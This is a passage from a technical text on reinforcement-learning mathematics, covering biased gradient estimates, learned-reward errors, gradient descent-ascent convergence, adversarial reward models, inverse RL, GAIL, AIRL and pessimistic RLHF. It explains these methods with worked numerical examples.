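The estimators so far rely on the objective being an average over histories. If the objective is instead the square of the expected return $J$, its gradient is $2J\, \nabla_\theta J$, a product of two averages. A program that estimates both factors from the same history estimates the average of a product, which generally differs from the product of the averages.

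In the two-action problem with $p = 0.5$, the correct gradient is 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. Using a single sample for both factors gives the estimate $2R^2$ times the score, which averages 0.5, twice the correct value. Double sampling uses two independent histories $h$ and $h'$ instead, and its estimate $2R(h')\, R(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)$ averages the correct 0.25.

Polynomials of higher degree need more samples. Davis and Recht show that a group of $M$ answers is enough to estimate the gradient of any polynomial in the success probability of degree $M$ or less. The logarithm is not a polynomial, so a fixed number of samples gives only an approximation. For example, a program could draw $M$ answers, average the scores of the correct ones, and skip the update if there are none. Its average gradient is

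$$\big(1 - (1-p)^M\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

At $p = 0.05$ and $M = 8$, the expected estimate is only 34% of the gradient of $\log p$. Davis and Recht remove the bias by sampling until a chosen number of correct answers appears. At $p = 0.05$, this takes an average of 20 attempts per correct answer, and it never finishes if the policy cannot solve the problem.

The same problem can affect a reward model's loss. A programmer might set the zero point of the scores with a penalty on the square of their average. The square of a batch average has expectation

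$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R_\phi^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[R_\phi]\big)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_\phi)}{n}.$$

The second term's gradient in $\phi$ makes the model give all replies more similar scores. The term is negligible with large batches, and multiplying the averages of two independent half-batches removes it.

A similar problem arises for world models and critics when the loss squares an average over possible next observations. An unbiased gradient estimate then requires two independent samples of the next observation, given the same history and action. A simulator can return to the same point to draw the second sample, but a real robot usually can't.

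### Errors in the learned reward

All these repairs make the estimate accurate for the reward that the program uses. If that reward is wrong, the policy still follows the wrong gradient. Let the learned reward be $R_\phi(h) = R^*(h) + e(h)$, where $e(h)$ is its error on history $h$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_\phi(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)\right] = \nabla_\theta J^*(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\left[e(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)\right].$$

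The last term is the difference between the policy's update and the gradient of true return. Because the score has mean zero, this term equals the covariance between the error and the score. For a single parameter, its size is at most the product of their standard deviations.

In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study policies trained on histories from a learned world model and scores from a learned reward model. They prove a version of this result for per-step rewards and histories from the true environment. With $K$ independent histories, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient is the variance of one estimate divided by $K$, plus the squared length of the missing term, so adding histories reduces only the first part.

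A reward model can be accurate on almost every sample and still reverse the gradient. Suppose the policy picks action 1 with probability 0.99 and action 2 otherwise, and the true rewards are 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The reward model scores action 1 correctly but gives action 2 a score of 2, so it is right on 99% of the policy's samples and its average error is 0.02. The true gradient with respect to the logit of action 1 is 0.99 × 0.01 × (1 − 0) = 0.0099. The reward model's error adds 0.01 × 2 × (−0.99) = −0.0198, which makes the gradient −0.0099. The policy slowly takes action 2 more often, and the true return falls from 0.99 towards 0 while the learned return rises towards 2.

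The missing term is zero for some kinds of error. If a reward model scores replies to one prompt too high and replies to another too low, but is off by the same amount for every reply to a given prompt, the error acts as a baseline. It may add noise, but it doesn't change the average gradient.

Potential-based shaping also leaves the gradient alone. Suppose the learned reward includes a bonus at each step equal to the change in some quantity $\Phi$, such as a robot's closeness to a door. Without discounting, the bonuses over an episode add up to

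$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \dots + (\Phi_T - \Phi_{T-1}) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0.$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every episode, the total bonus is $-\Phi_0$, which the robot's actions cannot change. Any gain from approaching the door is cancelled by the end. With discounting, the bonus must be $\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ for the terms to cancel in the same way. If episodes can end with different values of $\Phi$, the total depends on the robot's actions and the gradient is biased again.

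Independent noise with an average of zero also cancels. Timor and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in each reward, $H$ the number of steps, and $W^2$ the average over episodes of the largest squared score in an episode. The estimate stays unbiased, and its variance rises by at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, H\, W^2}{K (1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the two-action problem with $p = 0.5$, noise with a variance of 1 raises the variance of a single estimate from 0.0625 to 0.3125. Averaging over 100 histories reduces the variance to about 0.003.

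Timor and colleagues use the bound to compare cheap and careful labels. If a label for one history costs $c$ and has noise variance $\sigma^2(c)$, the added variance for a fixed labelling budget is proportional to $c\, \sigma^2(c)$. When doubling the price halves the noise variance, cheap and careful labels add the same variance. When some noise remains at any price, the cheapest labels add the least. This calculation leaves out the cost of generating the histories, and including it would favour fewer, better labels.

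The result applies when the noise is fresh for each label, such as random mistakes by different people. A fitted reward model usually gives the same reply the same score every time. If random mistakes in its training data make it overrate a reply, it will overrate that reply throughout training, and sampling the reply again won't average the error away.

A checker that rejects right answers with probability $a$ and accepts wrong ones with probability $b$ falls between these cases. The average reward is then $b + (1 - a - b) R^*$, so the gradient is $1 - a - b$ times the true one. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the policy learns in the right direction at 70% of the speed. If $a + b$ exceeds 1, the direction reverses.

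An engineer who knows both rates can recover the correct average by subtracting $b$ and dividing by $1 - a - b$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated the rates for existing reward models and corrected for them. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths tasks and 1.5 points on code, compared with using the same reward models uncorrected. A correction with two fixed rates assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, which would no longer hold if the policy learned which wrong answers pass.

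When the reward model trains against the policy, its updates add to $e(h)$. In the earlier example with $p = 0.9$, one opposite-signed step narrowed the gap between the two actions' scores from 1 to 0.92. If the original scores were correct, that change is an error. After about a dozen more such steps with no data-fit term, action 2 would have the higher score. The gradient of the learned return would still be exact for both sets of parameters, but following it would move the policy towards the worse action.

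## Where opposite-signed updates converge

Opposite-signed updates on a shared objective are usually called gradient descent-ascent. They may not converge even when both players' gradients are unbiased. The paired steps don't follow the gradient of any single function, so no quantity has to improve from step to step.

### The smallest example

Suppose a reward model gives action 1 a score of $d/2$ and action 2 a score of $-d/2$, so $d$ is the gap between them. The policy takes action 1 with probability $p$. With $x = p - 1/2$, the learned return is

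$$J = p\,\frac{d}{2} - (1-p)\,\frac{d}{2} = x\,d.$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the policy's parameter be $p$ itself. The policy raises $J$ and the reward model lowers it, both with step size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\, x_t.$$

The pair can rest only at $x = 0$ and $d = 0$, where the policy picks at random between two actions with equal scores. But the updates move away from this point. Squaring and adding the two equations gives

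$$x_{t+1}^2 + d_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + d_t^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per step, so after 100 steps it is about 1.64 times as large. The pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps. If it starts at $p = 0.6$ and $d = 0$, the policy reaches a probability of 0 or 1 after about 340 steps. From then on, the policy swings between always taking action 1 and always taking action 2.

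Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the pair takes 1,000 steps to go equally far around the solution, and its distance from the solution grows by 5%. Sampling noise speeds up the outward drift. If the two gradient estimates are unbiased with total variance $\sigma^2$, each step adds another $\eta^2 \sigma^2$ to the expected squared distance, so the pair drifts away even if it starts exactly at the solution.

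*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses the same game to explain why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. In these systems, one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

### Adding evidence about the reward

Now add a data-fit term, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(d - d_0)^2$, to the reward model's loss. Here $d_0$ is the gap that best fits the recorded evidence, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises other values. The reward model's update becomes

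$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\,\big[x_t + \lambda\,(d_t - d_0)\big].$$

Unless $p$ has reached 0 or 1, the policy stops moving only when the two scores are equal, at $d = 0$. The reward model stops there only if $x = \lambda d_0$. With $d_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, this gives $x = 0.2$, so the pair settles at $p = 0.7$ and $d = 0$. If the evidence is correct and the true gap is 0.5, this mixed policy earns 0.1, compared with 0.25 for always taking action 1.

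The learned reward is now the same for each action, although the evidence favours action 1. Only the policy still reflects that preference. An engineer who reused this reward model to rank replies or train another policy would lose the information in the comparisons.

With $\lambda = 2$, the formula would give $x = 1$, but $x$ cannot exceed 0.5. The policy therefore settles at $p = 1$, and the reward model at $d = 0.5 - 0.5/2 = 0.25$. The reward model still scores action 1 higher, by half the fitted gap. The policy stops mixing actions and always chooses action 1 once $\lambda d_0$ reaches 0.5, which can happen because the evidence shows a large gap or because the loss gives the evidence enough weight.

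That weight depends on the data and on whether the code averages or sums the losses. Suppose people preferred action 1 in 7 out of 10 comparisons, and the data-fit term is the average Bradley–Terry loss. Its slope at $d = 0$ is $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$, so the pair again settles at $p = 0.7$. A thousand comparisons with the same 70% majority would give the same policy, because the average doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. If the code sums the ten losses instead, the slope is ten times as steep and the policy always takes action 1.

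The data-fit term also has to be strong enough to stop the spiral. While the policy still spreads its probability over more than one action, the pair converges only if the term's weight $\lambda$ is larger than the step size $\eta$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 1.5% per step on average. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and the same $\eta$, the pair still spirals outwards.

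### Saddle points and leader-follower solutions

Let $F(\theta, \phi)$ be the learned return plus the data-fit term. A saddle point is a pair $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$ such that, for every $\theta$ and $\phi$,

$$F(\theta, \phi^*) \le F(\theta^*, \phi^*) \le F(\theta^*, \phi).$$

At a saddle point of $F$, the policy cannot raise $F$ by changing $\theta$ alone, and the model cannot lower it by changing $\phi$ alone. In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone.

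In a leader-follower solution, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player chooses first and the other responds. If the policy leads, it maximises its worst-case return,

$$J_{\min}(\theta) = \min_\phi F(\theta, \phi).$$

This is the natural aim for an engineer who will deploy the policy and discard the model that trained against it.

A saddle point may not exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example $\sin(\theta + \phi)$, where the policy adjusts $\theta$ to raise the value and the model adjusts $\phi$ to lower it. For any $\theta$, some $\phi$ brings the value down to −1, and for any $\phi$, some $\theta$ brings it up to 1. At least one of the two can therefore always improve its result by changing its parameter, so no pair is stable, but leader-follower solutions exist whichever moves first.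 Jin and colleagues show that a leader-follower solution always exists if the objective is continuous and the parameters come from closed, bounded sets.

The two orders give the same value when the objective is concave in the policy and convex in the model, with suitable limits on both. The learned return is linear in the probabilities of histories and, for a table of scores, linear in the scores. The order therefore doesn't matter for some preference-learning problems if the players choose probabilities and scores directly. In practice, training changes the weights of neural networks, and the guarantee doesn't extend to those.

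### Changing the updates

With alternating updates, the reward model's step uses the policy's new value $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$. In the example without a data-fit term, the quantity $x^2 + d^2 + \eta x d$ stays constant, so the pair moves around a closed oval and neither diverges nor converges. With $\eta = 0.1$, its distance from the saddle point varies by about 5%. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating steps stay bounded in all games of this bilinear form if the step size is small enough.

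When the iterates cycle like this, their average converges to the saddle point. Each step changes $d$ by $-\eta$ times the current $x$, so the average of $x$ over $t$ steps is $(d_0 - d_t)/(\eta t)$, where $d_0$ is now the starting value of $d$. With alternating updates, $d_t$ stays bounded and the average shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. With simultaneous updates, $d_t$ grows exponentially, so the average diverges too. Gidel and colleagues prove both results.

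This method averages probabilities. With neural networks, a program can get the same effect by saving past policies and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. Averaging the networks' weights generally produces a different policy.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) uses regret to explain why averaging works. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by making the best fixed choice against the same sequence of opponent moves. With alternating updates in bilinear games, a player's total regret stays bounded however long training lasts, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

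Extragradient steps also approach the saddle point, but without averaging. The program takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original position. In the example, each update multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. After 100 updates, the distance is about 0.61 times its starting value with $\eta = 0.1$ and about 0.00003 times with $\eta = 0.5$.

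Each extragradient update requires two gradients. In reinforcement learning, computing the second gradient requires either histories from the trial policy or importance weights. Gidel and colleagues propose a version that reuses the previous trial gradient, so each update needs only one new gradient. On a standard set of small images, their methods improved two measures of image quality by 4–6% over an earlier system.

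Unequal step sizes aim at a leader-follower solution. The leader takes small steps, and the follower takes larger ones so that it stays close to its best response. Jin and colleagues use an example which, with the signs set for a policy that maximises, is

$$F(\theta, \phi) = \theta^2 - 5\theta\phi + \phi^2.$$

The model's best response is $\phi = 2.5\,\theta$, which gives a worst-case return of $-5.25\,\theta^2$. If the policy is the leader, its best choice is therefore $\theta = 0$. The point $(0, 0)$ is not a saddle point, because at $\phi = 0$ the policy can increase $F$ by moving $\theta$ in either direction. The pair spirals away from this point when both players take steps of 0.01, but converges to it when the model's steps are increased to 0.02. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a large enough finite ratio of step sizes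 makes such points stable. Jin and colleagues prove a converse for extreme ratios, where the points that attract the updates are local leader-follower solutions, apart from degenerate cases.

Using different step sizes doesn't stop the spiral in the example $J = xd$. With step sizes of 0.01 for the policy and 0.1 for the reward model, the oscillations still grow by about 0.05% per step. A larger step size for one model helps only if that model has a definite best response to approach, which a data-fit term can provide.

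### Danskin's theorem

To climb the worst-case return directly, a program needs the gradient of $J_{\min}(\theta)$. This looks difficult, because changing $\theta$ also changes the model's best response $\phi^*(\theta)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\min} = \nabla_\theta F(\theta, \phi^*) + \left(\frac{\partial \phi^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi^*).$$

At an optimum inside the allowed range, $\nabla_\phi F$ is zero, so the second term disappears. More generally, by Danskin's theorem, if the best response is unique, the gradient of the worst-case return is the partial gradient in $\theta$ with $\phi$ held at its optimum. The policy's term in the opposite-signed loss already provides this gradient.

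In the data-fit example, the best response is $d^* = d_0 - x/\lambda$, and substituting it gives

$$J_{\min}(x) = d_0\, x - \frac{x^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The slope of this function is $d_0 - x/\lambda = d^*$. It is also the slope of $xd$ in $x$ when $d$ is held at $d^*$, as the theorem requires. For $\lambda = 0.4$ the function peaks at $x = 0.2$, where the pair settled.

If there are several best responses, the worst-case return may have no gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general theorem for this case, which provides a slope for each direction. Suppose there is no data-fit term and $d$ can take any value between −1 and 1. The worst-case return is $-|x|$, and at $x = 0$ every $d$ is a best response. Moving $x$ in either direction lowers the worst-case return, but a program that selected $d = 0.7$ would compute a slope of 0.7 and move the policy away from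 the optimum.

The theorem also requires the policy and the model to share the objective $F$. If the reward model minimises only its error on comparisons of the policy's latest output, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, $\nabla_\phi J$ is generally not zero at the model's optimum. The policy's partial gradient then omits the effect of changes in the policy on the future reward model.

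### Stopping before the model reaches its optimum

In practice, a program stops after a limited number of steps on $\phi$, before reaching $\phi^*$. This biases the policy's gradient in proportion to the distance $|\phi - \phi^*|$. In the example, a gap of $d^* + e$ gives the policy a gradient of $d^* + e$, so the bias is exactly $e$. The value of $F$ is off by only $\lambda e^2 / 2$, so a reported return can be nearly correct while its gradient is noticeably wrong.

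Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, compare this plug-in gradient with two alternatives. The implicit estimator adds a correction based on second derivatives:

$$\nabla_\theta F - \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} F\, \big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} F\big]^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi F.$$

The corrected gradient's error is second order, so reducing the error in $\phi$ tenfold reduces the gradient's error a hundredfold. In the example, the correction equals $-e$ and removes the bias. For a large network, however, computing the correction requires solving a very large system of equations. The other option is to differentiate through the model's training steps, which is nearly as accurate if those steps converge well. Noisy training of $\phi$ with a constant step size leaves some error in the gradient however long it runs. Ablin and colleagues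 find that this error is proportional to the square root of the step size for the plug-in gradient, and to the step size itself for the two alternatives.

A persistent error moves the point where training ends. If $e$ stays at 0.1 in the example with $\lambda = 0.4$, the policy settles at $p = 0.74$ instead of 0.70, whatever its own step size. Worst-case return falls by only 0.002, because the function is flat near its peak. *IGT-OMD* (2026) proves the same pattern for a similar quadratic problem, where the shift is proportional to the error and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error.

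Restarting the model can cause such an error. Suppose the program resets $d$ to its fitted value of 0.5 before each policy update, then takes five steps of size 0.5 towards the best response. These steps remove about two thirds of the initial error, and the policy settles at $p \approx 0.80$. Stopping early therefore makes the policy less cautious than the loss is meant to make it. If the program continues from the previous $d$ instead, the error shrinks as the policy changes more slowly.

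### A convergence theorem for two time scales

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, prove that one step for each player per round is enough if the leader moves slowly. In the notation used here, the policy leads and the theorem assumes the following:

- Moving the parameters by a distance $r$ changes the gradient of $F$ by at most $\ell r$.
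- For every $\theta$, $F$ curves upwards in $\phi$ with curvature at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction (strong convexity).
- The parameters $\phi$ stay in a bounded convex set of diameter $D$, and the program moves them back to the nearest allowed point if a step takes them outside.
- Sampled gradients are unbiased and have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.

The objective can have any shape in $\theta$ as long as the worst-case return has an upper bound. Let $\kappa = \ell/\mu$. The model's step size is of order $1/\ell$ and the policy's is of order $1/(\kappa^2 \ell)$, so the model's steps are larger by a factor of about $\kappa^2$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the initial worst-case return and the best possible one. With exact gradients, the updates visit a policy where $\nabla J_{\min}$ has length at most $\varepsilon$ within a number of steps of order

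$$\frac{\kappa^2 \ell \Delta + \kappa\, \ell^2 D^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With sampled gradients, the total number of samples is of order $\kappa^3/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many. The proof uses the fact that the model's best response moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as the policy. If the policy moves slowly, the best response is nearly fixed, and the model's error stays small on average.

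The suggested step-size ratio grows as the evidence weakens. In the data-fit example, where $\mu$ is $\lambda$, $\kappa$ is about 3 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and the suggested ratio is about 9. At $\lambda = 0.04$, $\kappa$ is about 26 and the ratio is about 650. These ratios are sufficient but not always necessary, since equal steps of 0.1 also converge at $\lambda = 0.4$.

The guarantee applies to at least one policy visited during training, not necessarily the last one. A small gradient doesn't imply a good policy, because the gradient can also be small when the policy almost never takes the better action.

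Strong convexity is the hardest assumption to meet. A quadratic penalty on the parameters can satisfy it for a reward model that is linear in them. Comparisons alone cannot, because adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. Neural reward models and world models generally don't satisfy the assumption.

If $F$ is convex in $\phi$ but not strongly so, Lin and colleagues still prove a result, but it requires more samples, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$. This result also covers only the policy. In the example without a data-fit term and with $d$ limited to between −1 and 1, if the policy's steps are 100 times smaller than the model's, $p$ stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 while $d$ keeps swinging across its whole range.

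Lin and colleagues also trained image classifiers against an adversary that altered the images. One method took 20 adversary steps before each classifier step, with equal step sizes, while the other alternated single steps and made the classifier's steps 20 times smaller. The single-step method reached higher accuracy for the same training time on all three datasets, so completing the inner optimisation was not worth the extra time in these experiments. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) later extended the theory's guarantees to objectives with kinks, which many neural networks have.

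### Policy gradients in zero-sum games

Stronger guarantees are possible when both players act in a zero-sum Markov game, where their joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. A world model that chooses the next observation can be the second player. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2025) proves that policy-gradient methods can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium in a broad class of these games. The number of steps and samples needed grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, the numbers of states and actions, and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

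Their methods add a penalty based on how often one player visits each state and takes each action. The penalty gives that player a unique best response that changes smoothly with the opponent's policy, much as the data-fit term does in the example. The players then either alternate with unequal step sizes, or one takes many steps for each step of the other. The proof relies on the return being well behaved as a function of these visit frequencies, even though it is not concave in the policy's parameters.

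*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) treats the two players identically. Each iteration evaluates the current pair of policies and then solves a small game in every state, with a penalty that shrinks over time. Without the penalty, symmetric updates like this can cycle. Li measures progress by the duality gap, which is the return if the maximising player switched to its best response, minus the return if the minimising player switched to its own. In the example $J = xd$ with $d$ between −1 and 1, the gap is $|d|/2 + |x|$, which is zero only at the saddle point.

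The method reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ in $O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2)$ iterations, so going from an accuracy of 0.01 to 0.0001 only about doubles the number of iterations. But it needs exact evaluations in a game with finitely many states and actions, and it solves a game in each state instead of taking gradient steps. Kalogiannis and colleagues' result allows sampled gradients, but it assumes a separate set of action probabilities for every state, which a neural network doesn't have.

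## Training a reward model against a policy

A reward model trained with the opposite sign to the policy can keep lowering all its scores together, because the loss on recorded comparisons depends only on differences between scores. In the two-action problem, the derivatives of the return with respect to the two scores always sum to 1, so with a step size of 0.1 each update lowers the average score by 0.05, whatever the policy does. After 1,000 updates, the average has fallen by 50.

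The policy learns nothing from this fall because a constant shift only acts as a baseline. The adversary's objective must therefore also be a difference.

### The gradient as one expectation minus another

Choose a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ as a reference, such as a human demonstrator or the language model before reinforcement learning. The reward model then lowers the policy's score relative to the reference's score:

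$$F(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R_\phi(h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[R_\phi(h')\right].$$

Neither distribution of histories contains $\phi$, so the gradient moves inside both averages:

$$\nabla_\phi F = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(h')\right].$$

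Adding a constant to every score changes both averages equally, so $F$ stays the same and training on it doesn't favor shifting all the scores up or down. The reference term doesn't contain $\theta$, so it doesn't change the policy's gradient.

The two averages need different samples. The average over $\pi_\theta$ needs histories from the current policy, and the program can reuse the batch that it collected for the policy's own update. The average over $\pi_{\text{base}}$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so a stored set of demonstrations or reference replies will do throughout training. For a chatbot, both sets of replies should answer the same prompts. Otherwise the reward model can lower $F$ by giving low scores to every reply on the policy's prompts, which is the constant shift again, one prompt at a time. For one history of each kind, the loss is

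$$L(h, h') = -B_\theta(h)\, \mathrm{sg}\big(R_\phi(h)\big) + R_\phi(h) - R_\phi(h').$$

Suppose the policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and the reference takes it with probability $q = 0.6$. The slopes of $F$ with respect to the two scores are 0.3 and −0.3. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 lowers the first score from 1 to 0.97 and raises the second from 0 to 0.03, so their average stays at 0.5.

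$F$ equals $(p - q)\,d$, where $d$ is the gap between the two actions' scores. This is the game from the convergence examples with $q$ in place of 1/2. Without other evidence, its only equilibrium is where the policy copies the reference and both actions have equal scores. Adding the data-fit term $\frac{\lambda}{2}(d - d_0)^2$ moves the equilibrium to $p = q + \lambda d_0$, unless this exceeds 1, so the evidence about rewards determines how far the policy moves from the reference. For $q = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $d_0 = 0.5$, the equilibrium is at $p = 0.8$.

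### Inverse reinforcement learning

If the only evidence is a set of demonstrations, the demonstrator is the natural reference. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. In its max-min form, the reward model makes the demonstrator look as good as possible compared with the best policy that training can find:

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[R_\phi(h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[R_\phi(h)\right] - \beta H(\pi_\theta) \Big\}.$$

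Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and $\beta$ sets how much the policy gains from higher entropy.

This looks like a contest, but it is also ordinary statistics. Take a problem with one decision per episode. For a given reward, the best policy is $\pi_\phi(h) = e^{R_\phi(h)/\beta}/Z_\phi$, where $Z_\phi$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this policy gives

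$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[R_\phi(h)\right] - \beta \log Z_\phi = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(h)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, times $\beta$. Maximizing it over the reward therefore makes the demonstrator's choices as probable as possible, which is how maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward. The gradient is again a difference, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\nabla_\phi R_\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[\nabla_\phi R_\phi]$, so each step raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of the policy's own histories. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is zero when the policy's average features match the demonstrator's, which is the condition used in the older maximum-entropy method.

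The entropy term also keeps the reward from becoming flat. Suppose the demonstrator takes action 1 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$. The policy reproduces this split when action 1 scores $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher than the other action. Without the entropy term, the policy would mix the two actions only if their scores were equal.

*Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gradient has the same form, up to a constant factor, in problems with many steps. Its method, AIHF, adds the log-likelihood of recorded comparisons to that of the demonstrations. Each round improves the policy on the current reward for a few training steps, then updates $\phi$ using sampled demonstrations, comparison pairs, and histories generated by the improved policy. The exact gradient requires samples from the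 best policy for the current reward, so sampling from a partly trained policy biases the gradient estimate.

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two equally good actions. A hundred demonstrations split evenly between them, and ten comparisons favour action 1 by six to four. Standard RLHF takes no account of which source has more data. It fits the reward to the comparisons alone and gives action 1 a probability of 0.6. AIHF in effect pools the counts and gives 56/110, or about 0.51. Each method gives the same answer as before if the sample sizes are reversed, with ten demonstrations splitting six to four and a hundred comparisons splitting evenly.

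They also trained three simulated robots to move, using 10,000 high-quality demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons of low- and medium-quality behaviour. AIHF clearly outperformed RLHF, even though it started from a random policy and RLHF started from one that imitated the demonstrations. However, AIHF's reward model was trained on good demonstrations, while RLHF's was trained only on comparisons of worse behaviour. The result supports using both kinds of data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lowering the policy's scores.

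### Generative adversarial imitation

Solving a reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward is slow. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, replaces the reward model with a classifier $D_\phi(s, a)$, which estimates the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the demonstrator. (Their paper labels the two classes the other way round.) Training repeats four steps:

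1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Update the classifier to raise $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D_\phi] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log(1 - D_\phi)]$, which rewards it for telling the two sources apart.
3. Give each of the policy's actions the reward $-\log(1 - D_\phi(s,a))$, which is high if the classifier takes it for the demonstrator's.
4. Update the policy on these rewards with a policy-gradient step, usually with an entropy bonus.

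If the classifier is the sigmoid of a score $f_\phi$, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[(1 - D_\phi)\, \nabla_\phi f_\phi\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[D_\phi\, \nabla_\phi f_\phi\right].$$

This is the earlier difference with weights added. A demonstration that the classifier already recognises has a weight near zero, so the scores don't diverge as easily as with a plain difference.

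Suppose there is only one state with two actions, and the demonstrator takes action 1 in 80% of cases while the policy takes it in 50%. The best classifier outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 for action 1 and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29 for action 2. The rewards are about 0.96 and 0.34, so the policy learns to take action 1 more often. Once the policy takes action 1 in 80% of cases, the classifier can't distinguish it from the demonstrator, so it outputs 1/2 for both actions, and both earn $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

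GAIL therefore produces a policy but no useful reward. A new policy trained on the final classifier would have no reason to prefer either action. The constant can also cause harm. The reward is positive at every step, so a policy that can affect when an episode ends can collect more reward by making the episode longer.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) set out to recover a usable reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's known probabilities into the classifier:

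$$D_\phi(s,a) = \frac{e^{f_\phi(s,a)}}{e^{f_\phi(s,a)} + \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

The classifier still outputs 1/2 everywhere at equilibrium, but this now requires $f_\phi = \log \pi_\theta$. In the example, $f_\phi$ ends at $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for action 1 and $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for action 2. Maximum likelihood gives the same gap of 1.39 between the two values.

In problems with several steps, $f_\phi$ also contains information about the surroundings. A robot that walks left around a wall to reach a door will give "left" a high score. If someone moves the wall, that score misleads a new policy. AIRL therefore splits the function into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

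$$f_\phi(s, s') = g_\phi(s) + \gamma h_\phi(s') - h_\phi(s).$$

The shaping term can account for "left" leading towards the door, so that $g_\phi$ represents only the reward for reaching it. Fu and colleagues prove that $g_\phi$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic and its states are sufficiently connected. In their tests, the learned rewards still worked after they moved a barrier in a maze or disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A reward for a language model's replies doesn't fit the proof's conditions well, since it usually depends on the reply as well as the prompt.

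### Pessimism with recorded preferences

With comparisons instead of demonstrations, the danger is a reply that nobody compared and that the reward model happens to overrate. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, guard against it by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well:

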